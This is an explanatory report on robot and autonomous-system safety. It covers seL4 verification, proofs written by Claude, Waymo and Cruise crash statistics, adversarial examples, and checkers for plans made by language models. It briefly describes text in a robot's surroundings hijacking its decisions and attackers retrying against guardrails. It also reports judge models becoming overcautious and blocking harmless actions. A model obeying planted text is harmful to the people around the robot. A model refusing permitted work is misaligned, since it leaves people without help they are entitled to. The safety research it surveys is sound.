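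DARPA and the US Air Force are applying formal methods to the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, in a project that should take about 24 months. Defence Industry Europe's *DARPA and U.S. Air Force launch cyber resilience upgrade for MQ-9 Reaper* reports that the Air Force chose this drone partly because it posed relatively low technical and cultural barriers. Success would be encouraging, but it would not show that the method is as easy to apply to other aircraft.

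Some products already use seL4. The Chinese carmaker NIO builds its vehicle operating system on it, and the Dutch company MEP uses it in equipment that lets air traffic controllers talk to pilots. Engineers have also adapted a small reconnaissance robot, the Throwbot 3, to run on it. Another group has prototypes that run ROS 2, the newer version of the Robot Operating System, on seL4 for military ground vehicles.

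### Why household robots rarely use it

A company that sells robot vacuums competes on price and features, and loses sales if a proof delays the product by a year. Fisher and colleagues add that society has not traditionally held software companies responsible for the damage their bugs cause. If a company had to pay for that damage, a proof might be a good investment.

Makers also build on existing software, which for many robots means Linux and programs written for it. Moving all of it into one virtual machine is fairly easy but, as at Boeing, gives no protection until engineers divide it up. Dividing it up takes people who understand both the robot and the kernel.

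A panel at the 2026 seL4 conference set out to discuss a deadlock in which companies won't invest in formal verification without a market, the market won't grow unless authorities require it, and authorities won't require it until it is more mature.

The Cyber Resilience Act may ease this deadlock. June Andronick, who heads the foundation that supports seL4, made three proposals for adding formal verification to the European standard for operating systems under the Act. The standard's drafters accepted all three, though the standard was not yet final when she reported this. The earlier draft would have required makers of verified systems to supply weaker evidence as well, such as a scan for memory errors.

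But many consumer robots have simpler problems to fix first. The window cleaner and the exoskeleton that accepted Bluetooth commands from anyone nearby needed a login, which takes far less work to add than a proof and would protect them from far more people.

### Proofs written by AI

AI could remove much of the cost, because finding a proof is hard but checking one is routine. A program called a proof checker examines every step and rejects the proof if any step is wrong, so engineers don't have to trust the AI that wrote it. The AI can fail thousands of times before it produces a proof that passes.

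In *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, Galois, the company that created Ivory for HACMS, describes its early trial of Anthropic's coding agent. The agent could complete many complex steps alone but still needed an expert to act as its project manager.

By October 2026, proofs were being written on a much larger scale. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem report that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs have 180 million lines, about 375 times as many as seL4's.

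The libraries already had automated tests that fed them random inputs and checked for crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the team turned these tests into specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a failure. The proofs cover the compiled machine code, so they do not depend on the compiler. While trying to write them, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed.

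Mathematical proof could change the race between attackers and defenders. Bug-finding tools can miss flaws, but a proof that no input can corrupt a program's memory rules out all flaws of that type, however good the attacker's tools are.

The number of lines exaggerates the progress, however. Proofs about machine code are long because they deal with one instruction at a time. Most of these proofs also show only that a program won't fail in certain ways, which is much less than seL4's functional correctness. Claude went further with one program, proving that the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel follows its published standard.

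Robots need their own specifications, which are harder to get than a software library's existing tests. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that verifies software, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that writing the specification and choosing the right assumptions have become the bottleneck. For example, suppose an AI proves that a robot's speed setting never exceeds 1,000. The engineer meant millimetres per second, but the motors use centimetres per second. The proof is correct, but the robot can move at 10 metres per second instead of 1.

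Anthropic's test on 21 known bugs, mentioned earlier, also shows how much a good specification helps. In the test, reported in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026), Claude tried to prove the programs correct, so that a failed step would point to a bug. It found 8 of the bugs when it had to work out for itself what each program was supposed to do, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule that each bug broke.

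### Flaws in the checkers

The same research, published in December as Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), also found flaws in tools that programmers use to keep unsafe code out. One was the eBPF verifier, the part of Linux mentioned earlier that had more than a hundred errors. It checks small programs that users load into the kernel.

Another was the compiler for Rust, a programming language that engineers on several seL4 projects have chosen because it is meant to prevent memory errors. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-line program that reads memory it has already given up. The compiler should have rejected the program but accepted it because of a flaw that had been there for more than seven years.

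These findings are serious for anyone who relies on either tool, but they do not show that proofs like seL4's are wrong. The eBPF verifier and the Rust compiler are large, ordinary programs that nobody has fully proved correct. Proof checkers such as Lean and Isabelle, which checked seL4's proof, use a much smaller core to check each step. A bug in that core could still let a false proof through, but people have far less code to inspect.

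Bugs can also remain in the software around a proved program. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a test that fed random inputs to a version of zlib that had a proof in Lean. The test found a memory error in Lean's supporting software, which the program needs to run but the proof did not cover.

An older experiment gives the best comparison between proved and unproved code. Fisher and colleagues describe how the computer scientist John Regehr and others tested C compilers with random programs and found 325 bugs. A few were in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, but only in a part the proof didn't cover and in its description of the hardware. Every other compiler produced wrong results because of bugs in the parts that turn code into an efficient program. Regehr's team used six years of processor time looking for such a bug in CompCert and found none.

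## From 2016: the safety record of self-driving cars

The makers of self-driving cars cannot prove that a whole car is safe, so they have to drive it and count the crashes. Companies have done this over hundreds of millions of miles with *robotaxis*, taxis with no human driver. This is the largest measured trial of autonomous robots among the public.

### How many miles are enough?

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Both worked at RAND, an American research institute. They started from the 32,719 deaths on American roads in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. For 95 per cent confidence, the formula for failure-free testing, with miles in place of hours, gives a distance of

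−ln(0.05)/(1.09 × 10^−8) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

The figure is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 96 deaths, and at the human rate those would take 8.8 billion miles to occur. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists similar estimates by RAND, Mobileye and Volvo, which range from 5 to 30 billion miles depending on the improvement to be shown. It objects that all three rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are only a few crashes. An exact calculation for small numbers gives these distances:

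| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 5 | 964 million |
| 10 | 1.56 billion |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that self-driving cars were safe before they went on sale. Companies put them into service anyway, so most of the evidence has come from carrying paying passengers on ordinary streets. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In October, Alphabet's chief executive said that Waymo's autonomous mileage had passed 300 million, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026).

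Quartz (2026) reported that the total was a little over 220 million miles at the end of March, so the fleet was adding about 50 million miles every three months. At that pace, driving 275 million miles would take about 16 months, but driving 8.8 billion would take 44 years.

### Tempe, 2018

The first pedestrian death came much earlier, on the night of 18 March 2018, when a Volvo running Uber's experimental software hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, published its findings in 2019.

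The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 100 metres away. Firm braking would have stopped it in less than 30 metres. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object or a bicycle. Each time, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was moving into the car's path. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing.

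The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any emergency manoeuvre, because false alarms had been making the cars brake violently. The car travelled about 17 metres during that second. Uber had also decided that the car should not brake hard when doing so could no longer prevent a crash, even though it would have made the crash less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour and killed her.

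Volvo had fitted its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever the experimental software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the accident. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

The safety driver had been streaming a television programme on a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

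The safeguards therefore did not fail independently. Uber could accept a one-second delay and disable Volvo's built-in automatic braking system because it counted on the safety driver, whose attention had probably lapsed because the car so rarely needed help. The crash looks like one of Perrow's system accidents, but Jeffrey Ding's explanation of the Tornado shooting fits at least as well. Each weakness was a design decision that someone could have questioned beforehand.

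### San Francisco, 2023

The second case involved Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over out of traffic after such an impact, so it set off again and dragged the woman about 6 metres, at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

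Engineers hired by Cruise to investigate concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. Pulling over was meant to be the car's safe state, and after most collisions it is sensible. Here it was dangerous because the software had registered the event incorrectly, much as the Mars lander's software had incorrectly registered a landing.

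Cruise staff played a video of the crash to officials the next day but did not tell them about the dragging, and a bad internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to a collision. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

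Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) observe in *Rise of the machines* that these two crashes were enough to shut down both companies' programmes, although they may not be typical of how such cars crash. The Cruise case also matters for the statistics that follow, because the companies themselves file the reports they come from.

### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo publishes the number of crashes its driverless cars have had and the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It counts any contact between a moving or waiting Waymo car and another road user or object, whoever was at fault. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages for the 271.3 million miles to June 2026. The ranges allow for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but treat the human figures as exact.

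| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |

The size of the reduction depends on the kind of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers, and 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93. A careful car can do less to stop others from driving into it than to avoid driving into them, and Waymo's cars had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, about half the expected 169.

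These results agree with earlier work. Waymo's researchers, led by Kristofer Kusano, published a peer-reviewed comparison in 2025 that covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction at junctions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) studied driverless cars from every company that files federal reports. It could include companies that keep their mileage secret because it compares only the mix of crash types. This method does not measure crash rates, so a fleet with the same mix of crashes as human drivers could still crash ten times as often.

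### How to build a human benchmark

Everything in the table depends on the middle column, which nobody can observe directly. Waymo describes how its researchers estimate it.

1. They take police records of crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. They leave out motorways, because Waymo has driven few miles on them.
2. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles, but each driver has had one per 100. A robotaxi's record resembles the driver's, so comparing it with the number of crashes would make it look almost twice as bad as it is.
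3. They raise the human injury figures, because people do not report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. This multiplies the rate by 1/0.68, or about 1.5. Serious injuries and airbags get no such correction.
4. They give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most.

The last step can make a large difference. Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving in the centre. Their average is 2.8. A robotaxi that does 70 per cent of its driving in the centre should be compared with 4.8, the human average for that mix of driving.

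Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made their own comparison, which provides a useful check. They began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents off public roads, incidents in which a person was driving, and incidents that were not really crashes, such as a parking barrier touching a car. They judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported only 22 per cent of the remaining 736 to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name.

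That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, compared with about 900,000 in 222 billion miles of human driving. Waymo's crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate (95 per cent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with non-fatal injuries, it was 0.19 times the human rate (0.11 to 0.32).

The two studies agree on the ratio for injuries but not on the rates behind it. Waymo puts the human rate at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS put it at 1.49. For San Francisco, the figures are 6.71 and 1.27. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. Much of the rest is probably because the IIHS team used the average for the whole urban area, including its quieter suburbs. This may also explain why they found Waymo's overall crash rate only 35 per cent lower than the human rate in San Francisco but 76 per cent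 lower in Phoenix. The IIHS team's rate for Waymo is also lower, because they discarded minor incidents, so the two differences roughly cancel out in the ratio.

Some of the detailed results are weak. Teoh and colleagues report that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often than human-driven ones, but the confidence interval runs from 65 per cent less to 3 per cent more. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, based on two crashes. Three crashes involved cyclists, too few for the team to tell whether Waymo was better or worse than human drivers. Over Waymo's longer record, its cars had 9 injury crashes with cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65.

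The check was also not fully independent, because only Waymo knows how far its cars have driven. IIHS complains in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that no law requires companies to publish their mileage, and that Waymo's competitors don't. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how often those competitors' cars crash. Teoh and colleagues also warn that reading every crash description by hand will become impossible as fleets grow.

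### Empty cars and drunk drivers

Robotaxis often drive with no one inside who could be injured. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove nearly half their California miles without a passenger in the third quarter of 2026. In the IIHS data, 31 of the 64 crashes involved an empty car. 81 per cent of those 31 crashes damaged only property, compared with 55 per cent of the crashes with someone on board.

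Empty cars explain some of Waymo's advantage but not most of it. In the same data, someone was hurt or might have been in 21 of the 64 crashes. If every car had carried people, and they had come to harm as often as those in the occupied cars, there would have been about 29 such crashes. Waymo's rate would then have been roughly 66 per cent below the human rate instead of 75 per cent. Waymo also points out that its cars' airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off an airbag fell about as much as crashes that injured someone.

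Empty trips also add traffic. Waymo argues that its service would have to increase total driving by more than 80 per cent before it caused more crashes than it prevented. The threshold depends on what the robotaxi replaces, so this calculation is not quite right. If a robotaxi has 82 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile and replaces a trip by private car, it could drive more than five times as far before it caused more injury crashes than the car. If it replaces a walk or a train journey, even one mile may add to the total number of crashes.

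Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because it includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Kalra and Paddock cite figures linking alcohol to 41 per cent of fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues think it is legitimate to compare self-driving cars with either average or good drivers, but caution that a crash rate below the human one does not make a car "safe". The average is the relevant comparison for a regulator deciding whether to let robotaxis replace today's traffic, but a sober, careful driver deciding whether to take one home needs a comparison with good drivers. The nearest available evidence for that comes from a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo's help. It found 92 per cent fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for all human-driven cars and 90 per cent fewer than for recent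 models, but the recent-model group still includes drunk drivers.

In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) rejects the enthusiasts' conclusion and adds that there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes, even if the cars prove less dangerous. Waymo replies that society can have both, since private investors pay for the cars. The IIHS study published six months after Zipper's article leaves little doubt that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers in terms of injuries in the places it covered. We still don't know whether robotaxis are safer in terms of deaths.

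### Do the miles show fewer deaths?

Waymo's cars have driven more than RAND's 275 million miles, but RAND's calculation requires those miles to be free of deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving any company's self-driving cars from July 2021 to December 2024. Human drivers in their data were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been expected to be in 1.1 fatal crashes over the period, and the chance of their being in none was about one in three.

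At least two fatal crashes involving Waymos followed in 2025. In January a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. In September a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a stopped Waymo, and another vehicle then hit and killed the rider. Waymo's software does not seem to have caused either crash. But fatality figures for human drivers also include crashes the driver did not cause, so a fair comparison has to count both of these.

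At the human rate, there would be about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. If Waymo had only those two by June 2026, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a 6 per cent chance of having so few by luck, just above the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. One more fatal crash, or a slightly different benchmark, would change that figure considerably. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant finding about deaths, and it includes them in its category for serious injuries.

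The low number of serious injuries is encouraging because many of the factors that cause them, above all speed, also cause deaths. If Waymo's cars are involved in 80 per cent fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, about 500 million miles of driving should be enough to show it. At the pace of early 2026, they would reach that total in the second half of 2027.

The miles also come from many versions of the software. More than 80 per cent were driven after 2024, so the average mostly reflects recent versions, but no single version has driven close to 275 million miles. Waymo acknowledges that dividing the record by version would leave too few crashes to compare. It relies instead on tests before each release, which it describes in a *safety case*, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

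### The same mistake in every car

An average also hides mistakes that all the cars share. In December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix was towing a pickup at an angle across two lanes. A Waymo car mispredicted how the pickup would move and hit it. A few minutes later, another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. In February 2024 Waymo recalled the software in 444 cars. In 2025 it recalled the software in 1,212 cars that could hit chains and gates.

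In a recall of this kind, the company usually sends an update to its own fleet, often before it files the paperwork. This is much faster than the 2015 Jeep recall.

School buses were a harder case. American drivers must stop when a school bus puts out its stop sign, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo's cars driving past stopped school buses about 20 times, sometimes after Waymo had updated its software to prevent this. Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars that December, and the NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026. No child was hurt, so none of these incidents appears in an injury table, but high reliability organisations treat such near misses as warnings. Teoh and colleagues mention another NTSB investigation, into a Waymo car that hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries.

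### Fenced in by a map

Waymo's cars drive themselves only under conditions the company has chosen, which engineers call the *operational design domain*. They run only on city roads Waymo has mapped in advance, as Quartz notes. The domain may also exclude some weather, and the cities in Waymo's published record get hardly any snow. These limits reduce the number of unusual situations the software has to handle, so a low crash rate in Phoenix is weak evidence of how safe the cars would be on a mountain road in winter.

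A map is a less reliable limit than a physical fence, however, because software decides whether the car stays inside the mapped area. An error in the planner could take the car outside it unless a separate program enforces the boundary, as the geofence did on the Little Bird helicopter.

When a Waymo car encounters something unusual, it can also contact a remote worker, who gives it more information about the scene while the car's own software continues to drive. This is safer against attack than remote steering would be, because an intruder who could only send information might mislead the car but could not directly control its steering or brakes. Federal crash reports do not distinguish remote advice from remote control, and Teoh and colleagues want the regulator to make companies specify which one they use.

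Remote help can fail many cars at once, because they all depend on the same group of people. On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they sent a request for a worker to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the answers came late, and cars stood still in the road until Waymo suspended the service. The company said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day without trouble.

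A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly such a queue can form. Suppose 500 cars each ask for help once every 100 minutes, which makes five requests a minute, and the staff can answer ten a minute. If a power cut makes every car ask once every ten minutes, 50 requests arrive each minute and the backlog grows by 40 a minute. After 15 minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and the last will wait an hour. In Perrow's terms, the shared help desk had tightly coupled hundreds of cars that otherwise had little to do with one another.

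### When stopping is the hazard

A car that stops at the side of a quiet street is about as safe as a robot can be, but a car that stops in the middle of a junction blocks other people. In 2023, San Francisco's fire department recorded dozens of incidents in which driverless cars obstructed its crews.

In response to concern about unexpected stops, Waymo points out that its figures include every crash in which another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars. In the IIHS data, the Waymo car was stationary in 28 of the 64 crashes, though it may have been stopped for an ordinary reason, such as a red light. But Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its car, so its comparison with human drivers leaves out the harm when two drivers collide while swerving around the car or when it delays an ambulance. Police statistics treat human drivers the same way, so the comparison is consistent,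 but the omission matters more for a fleet in which many cars can stop at once.

The right response to a problem therefore depends on what the car has detected. The car should clear the road after a minor bump, but it must not move if a person is underneath. If a traffic light is dark, the car should usually continue carefully. An independent device can enforce a speed limit without this information, but it can't determine whether the car should stop or move.

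### No hijacking on record

None of the crashes in these studies and investigations was caused by someone taking over a robotaxi, although researchers had shown with the Jeep that strangers could control an ordinary car from miles away. Attacks on robotaxis have mostly been physical. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco found that they could immobilise a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. This exploited a safe state, stopping, and caused a nuisance rather than an injury.

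The clean record is weaker evidence of security than the mileage suggests. The data come from crashes that companies have to report, so they would not include an intrusion into a car's computer that had no visible effect.

How much this should worry people depends on how many people the worst case would kill and how likely it is. Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles a year, a distance over which human drivers would have about 4.4 fatal crashes. If the fleet prevents 80 per cent of those crashes, and each would have killed one person, it saves about 3.5 lives a year. A hijacking or a faulty update that killed 35 people would cancel ten years of that benefit, so the fleet still saves lives on average if the chance of such an event is below one in ten each year. If the event would kill 350, the chance has to be below one in a hundred.

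Nobody can get either probability from the crash record, because crash reports contain nothing about how well the maker isolates the driving computer from the passenger's screen, the help desk and the update service. A regulator would have to examine that isolation itself.

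## From 2022: robots controlled by learned models

Isolation can keep an intruder away from a robot's computer, but it can't prevent the robot's own software from making bad decisions. In many new robots, a neural network makes most of the decisions. Engineers can't check a network line by line, so the proofs that protected the Little Bird helicopter would cover only the software around the network. But a network trained on text and pictures from the internet may recognise dangers that no programmer thought to list.

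### From a spoken request to a movement

In 2022 researchers at Google used a *language model*, a neural network trained to predict how a text continues, to choose a robot's actions. Their system, SayCan, had a list of skills, such as finding or picking up a sponge. For each skill, it estimated how well the skill fitted the request and how likely the skill was to succeed from where the robot stood, then multiplied the two estimates. The robot carried out the skill with the highest product and then repeated the calculation. For example, "pick up the sponge" might score 0.6 for fit but 0.1 for success because no sponge was in reach. Its product would be 0.06, lower than the 0.27 for "find a sponge" (0.3 × 0.9).

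A year later, Google DeepMind's RT-2 did not use the list. It was an early *vision-language-action model*, which *HazardArena* (2026) defines as a model that maps images and instructions directly to robot actions. A robot with this design would handle the request "put the mug in the sink" roughly as follows.

1. Speech recognition software turns the sound into text.
2. The robot's software cuts the text into short pieces and the latest camera image into small squares. It converts all of them into numbers and joins them in one sequence.
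3. From this sequence the network calculates eight whole numbers. One indicates whether the task is finished, three give the hand's next change of position, three its rotation, and one the opening of the gripper.
4. Ordinary software converts these numbers into distances and angles. If 0 means 10 centimetres to the left and 255 means 10 centimetres to the right, then 153 means 2 centimetres to the right.
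5. A conventional controller works out how far each joint must turn and drives the motors.
6. The camera takes a new image, and steps 2 to 5 repeat until the network indicates that the task is finished.

For longer tasks, a separate language model often writes a plan first, such as walking to the table, grasping the mug and carrying it to the sink.

### One channel for orders and surroundings

The program that runs such a network is fairly simple and mostly multiplies and adds. The robot's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called *parameters*, that were adjusted during training. Engineers could prove that the program multiplies correctly and still not know whether the robot will serve coffee in a cup that held bleach. To prove that it won't, they would need a specification covering every cup, every liquid and everything that might have happened to either beforehand.

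Learned control also removes a barrier that HACMS relied on. On the quadcopter, image data could not become a flight command without the right key. A vision-language-action model processes the owner's words and the picture of the room in the same sequence, with nothing to prove which part came from the owner. The model can therefore treat a sentence on a poster as an order. UC Santa Cruz describes research in which misleading text in the surroundings hijacked the decisions of autonomous systems. Researchers have also made robots controlled by language models take harmful actions.

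Engineers can still put a speed limiter between the network and the motors, where no spoken or written instruction can change it. But they have no equally reliable way to make the network distinguish orders it should follow from words that are just part of its surroundings.

### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, to make a network give a wrong answer. Researchers demonstrated adversarial images in 2013 and then broke one defence after another. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues therefore looked for a proof that no defence can work.

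A colour picture 224 pixels square consists of 150,528 brightness values, each between 0 and 1, so it can be treated as a point in a cube with 150,528 dimensions. A classifier divides the cube into regions, one for each label.

1. Suppose the classifier labels at most half of the sphere "person". The rest covers at least half.
2. Extend the rest by a short distance in every direction. On a globe this adds little, since the southern hemisphere plus everything within 640 kilometres of it covers about 55 per cent of the surface. On a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, extending a hemisphere by the same angle covers more than 99 per cent, and other shapes of at least that size grow at least as much.
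3. Almost every point in the "person" region is therefore close to its edge.
4. If pictures of people are spread widely over the sphere, the classifier either gets almost all of them wrong already or will do so after a small change.

For the cube, the share of a class's images that the classifier gets wrong, or would get wrong after a change of at most *ε*, is at least

1 − *U* *e*^(−2π*ε*²)/(2π*ε*).

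The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in brightness. *U* is the highest density of the class's images anywhere in the cube, and equals 1 if they are spread evenly. If *U* is 1, a change of size 1 is enough for 99.97 per cent of images. Spreading that change evenly over all 150,528 values alters each by about a quarter of one per cent of its range, which is less than one step on the 256-step scale of an ordinary digital image. A related theorem covers changes to a few values, such as a sticker might cause. If *U* is 1, altering 745 values, or 0.5 per cent of them, is enough for 95 per cent of images.

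However, images with *U* at 1 look like television static. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so photographs fill only a tiny part of the cube and *U* is enormous. If every value in a class's images stayed within half of its range, *U* would be at least 2^150,528. The theorem would then guarantee nothing for changes smaller than about 129, which is equivalent to changing every value by a third of the full brightness range and would be obvious to anybody.

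The theorem also assumes that the classifier gives every input a label. Shafahi and colleagues point out that a classifier can avoid the theorem's conclusion if it is allowed to answer "don't know". An attacker could then force that answer, however, and perhaps keep a robot standing still. Even where adversarial examples exist, finding them might take too much computation.

Image size turned out not to be the main problem. Shafahi and colleagues proved that enlarging pictures of handwritten digits proportionally increases the change needed to fool every possible classifier. In their experiments, small photographs were much easier to attack than digits enlarged to about the same number of pixel values, which suggests that varied images are harder to protect. They concluded that the question in their title is "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the images, the attacker and how one measures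 a small change.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes other proofs, which assume that the classifier already makes some mistakes. If the inputs are spread out like points on a high-dimensional sphere, most of them lie close to one that the classifier gets wrong. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) cites work showing that robust classifiers can need far more training data or computation than ordinary ones, which would make robustness harder to achieve but not impossible.

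In 2023 Ambar Pal, Jeremias Sulam and René Vidal responded directly to the inevitability proofs by showing that robust classifiers can exist when each class is concentrated in a small part of the space of possible inputs, as photographs seem to be. Human vision supports their argument, because a change too small for anyone to see can't alter what a person recognises in a photograph. The proofs apply to every classifier, including a brain, so their assumptions must fail for ordinary photographs and invisible changes.

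Mathematics doesn't rule out a robot that sees as reliably as a person, but nobody has shown how to build one. An attacker in the street doesn't need to make changes that are invisible to people, because passers-by pay little attention to a strange poster.

### Checking the plan before the robot moves

If a network's plans can't be trusted, another program can check them before the robot acts on them. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker called RoboGuard. First, a separate language model, which the attacker is assumed not to control, uses a map of the robot's surroundings to make general safety rules specific. For example, a rule against blocking emergency exits might become "never stop in area 3". The model writes the specific rules in *temporal logic*, a notation for what must always, never or eventually happen. Conventional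 software then compares the plan with these rules and removes or changes the steps that break them.

In tests under attack, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92.3 per cent to 2.3 per cent. In the hardest test the share was 5.2 per cent. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 2.3 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made 30 would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

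RoboGuard also allowed all ten harmless tasks in the test. Ten tasks are too few to show that it rarely blocks harmless ones, because a checker that blocked 26 per cent of them would still have about a 5 per cent chance of allowing all ten. The second stage can enforce its rules exactly, but the rules may be wrong. If the map leaves out a child behind the sofa, the software will approve a plan that hits the child.

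*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the robotics conference IROS, uses a language model to judge whether a robot's plan is harmful. It focuses on harmful plans whose steps look innocent one at a time, such as putting medicine in a box and later throwing the box away. The checker ignores objects that the plan doesn't involve, judges each action in turn and updates a record of where everything is. To test it, the researchers started with 750 harmless household plans and created harmful versions by inserting 91 kinds of harmful behaviour.

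Giving the judge the whole plan at once worked well with some language models. Grok-3-mini flagged 95.5 per cent of the harmful plans, and only 7 per cent of its alarms were false. Phi-4, a smaller model, flagged just 50.7 per cent. Judging step by step helped the weaker models but made the stronger ones overcautious. When Grok-3-mini judged this way, 31 per cent of its alarms were false, and it flagged slightly fewer harmful plans. The stronger judges flagged robots for approaching a rubbish bin or throwing away clean towels. In a real home, where harmful plans should be much rarer than in the test, a far larger share of the alarms would be false.

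The judges also missed dangers that depended on how objects were related, such as when the robot put a bowl in a microwave with a spoon still in it. Checking a plan step by step took an average of 25 seconds with the fastest model and 204 seconds with Grok-3-mini. That delay may be acceptable before a robot starts cooking, but it is too long when somebody steps in front of the robot.

*HazardArena* tests two further defences: a vision-language model that checks actions while the robot works, and extra training on examples in which the robot refuses an unsafe request. Any checker built from a language model may fail in some of the same cases as the planner it checks, as happened with the 27 separately written missile programs.

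### Hazards in an ordinary kitchen

Many dangerous plans arise without an attacker. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 243 household tasks in simulated rooms, which contained an average of 96 objects and 12 potential hazards each. In one task, the model had to plan how to heat a slice of potato in a microwave that had a metal spoon inside. One potato in the kitchen had gone off, and a knife was dirty. Every task had at least one safe solution.

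The models received a complete written description of the room, so they couldn't fail by overlooking something in a picture. In a separate test, they judged whether 1,000 single actions were safe. These are the results for five of the models, using the most successful of five ways of prompting each model to plan.

| Model | Unsafe actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Plans that were safe and completed the task |
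|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-pro | 0.8% | 22.7% | 78.2% |
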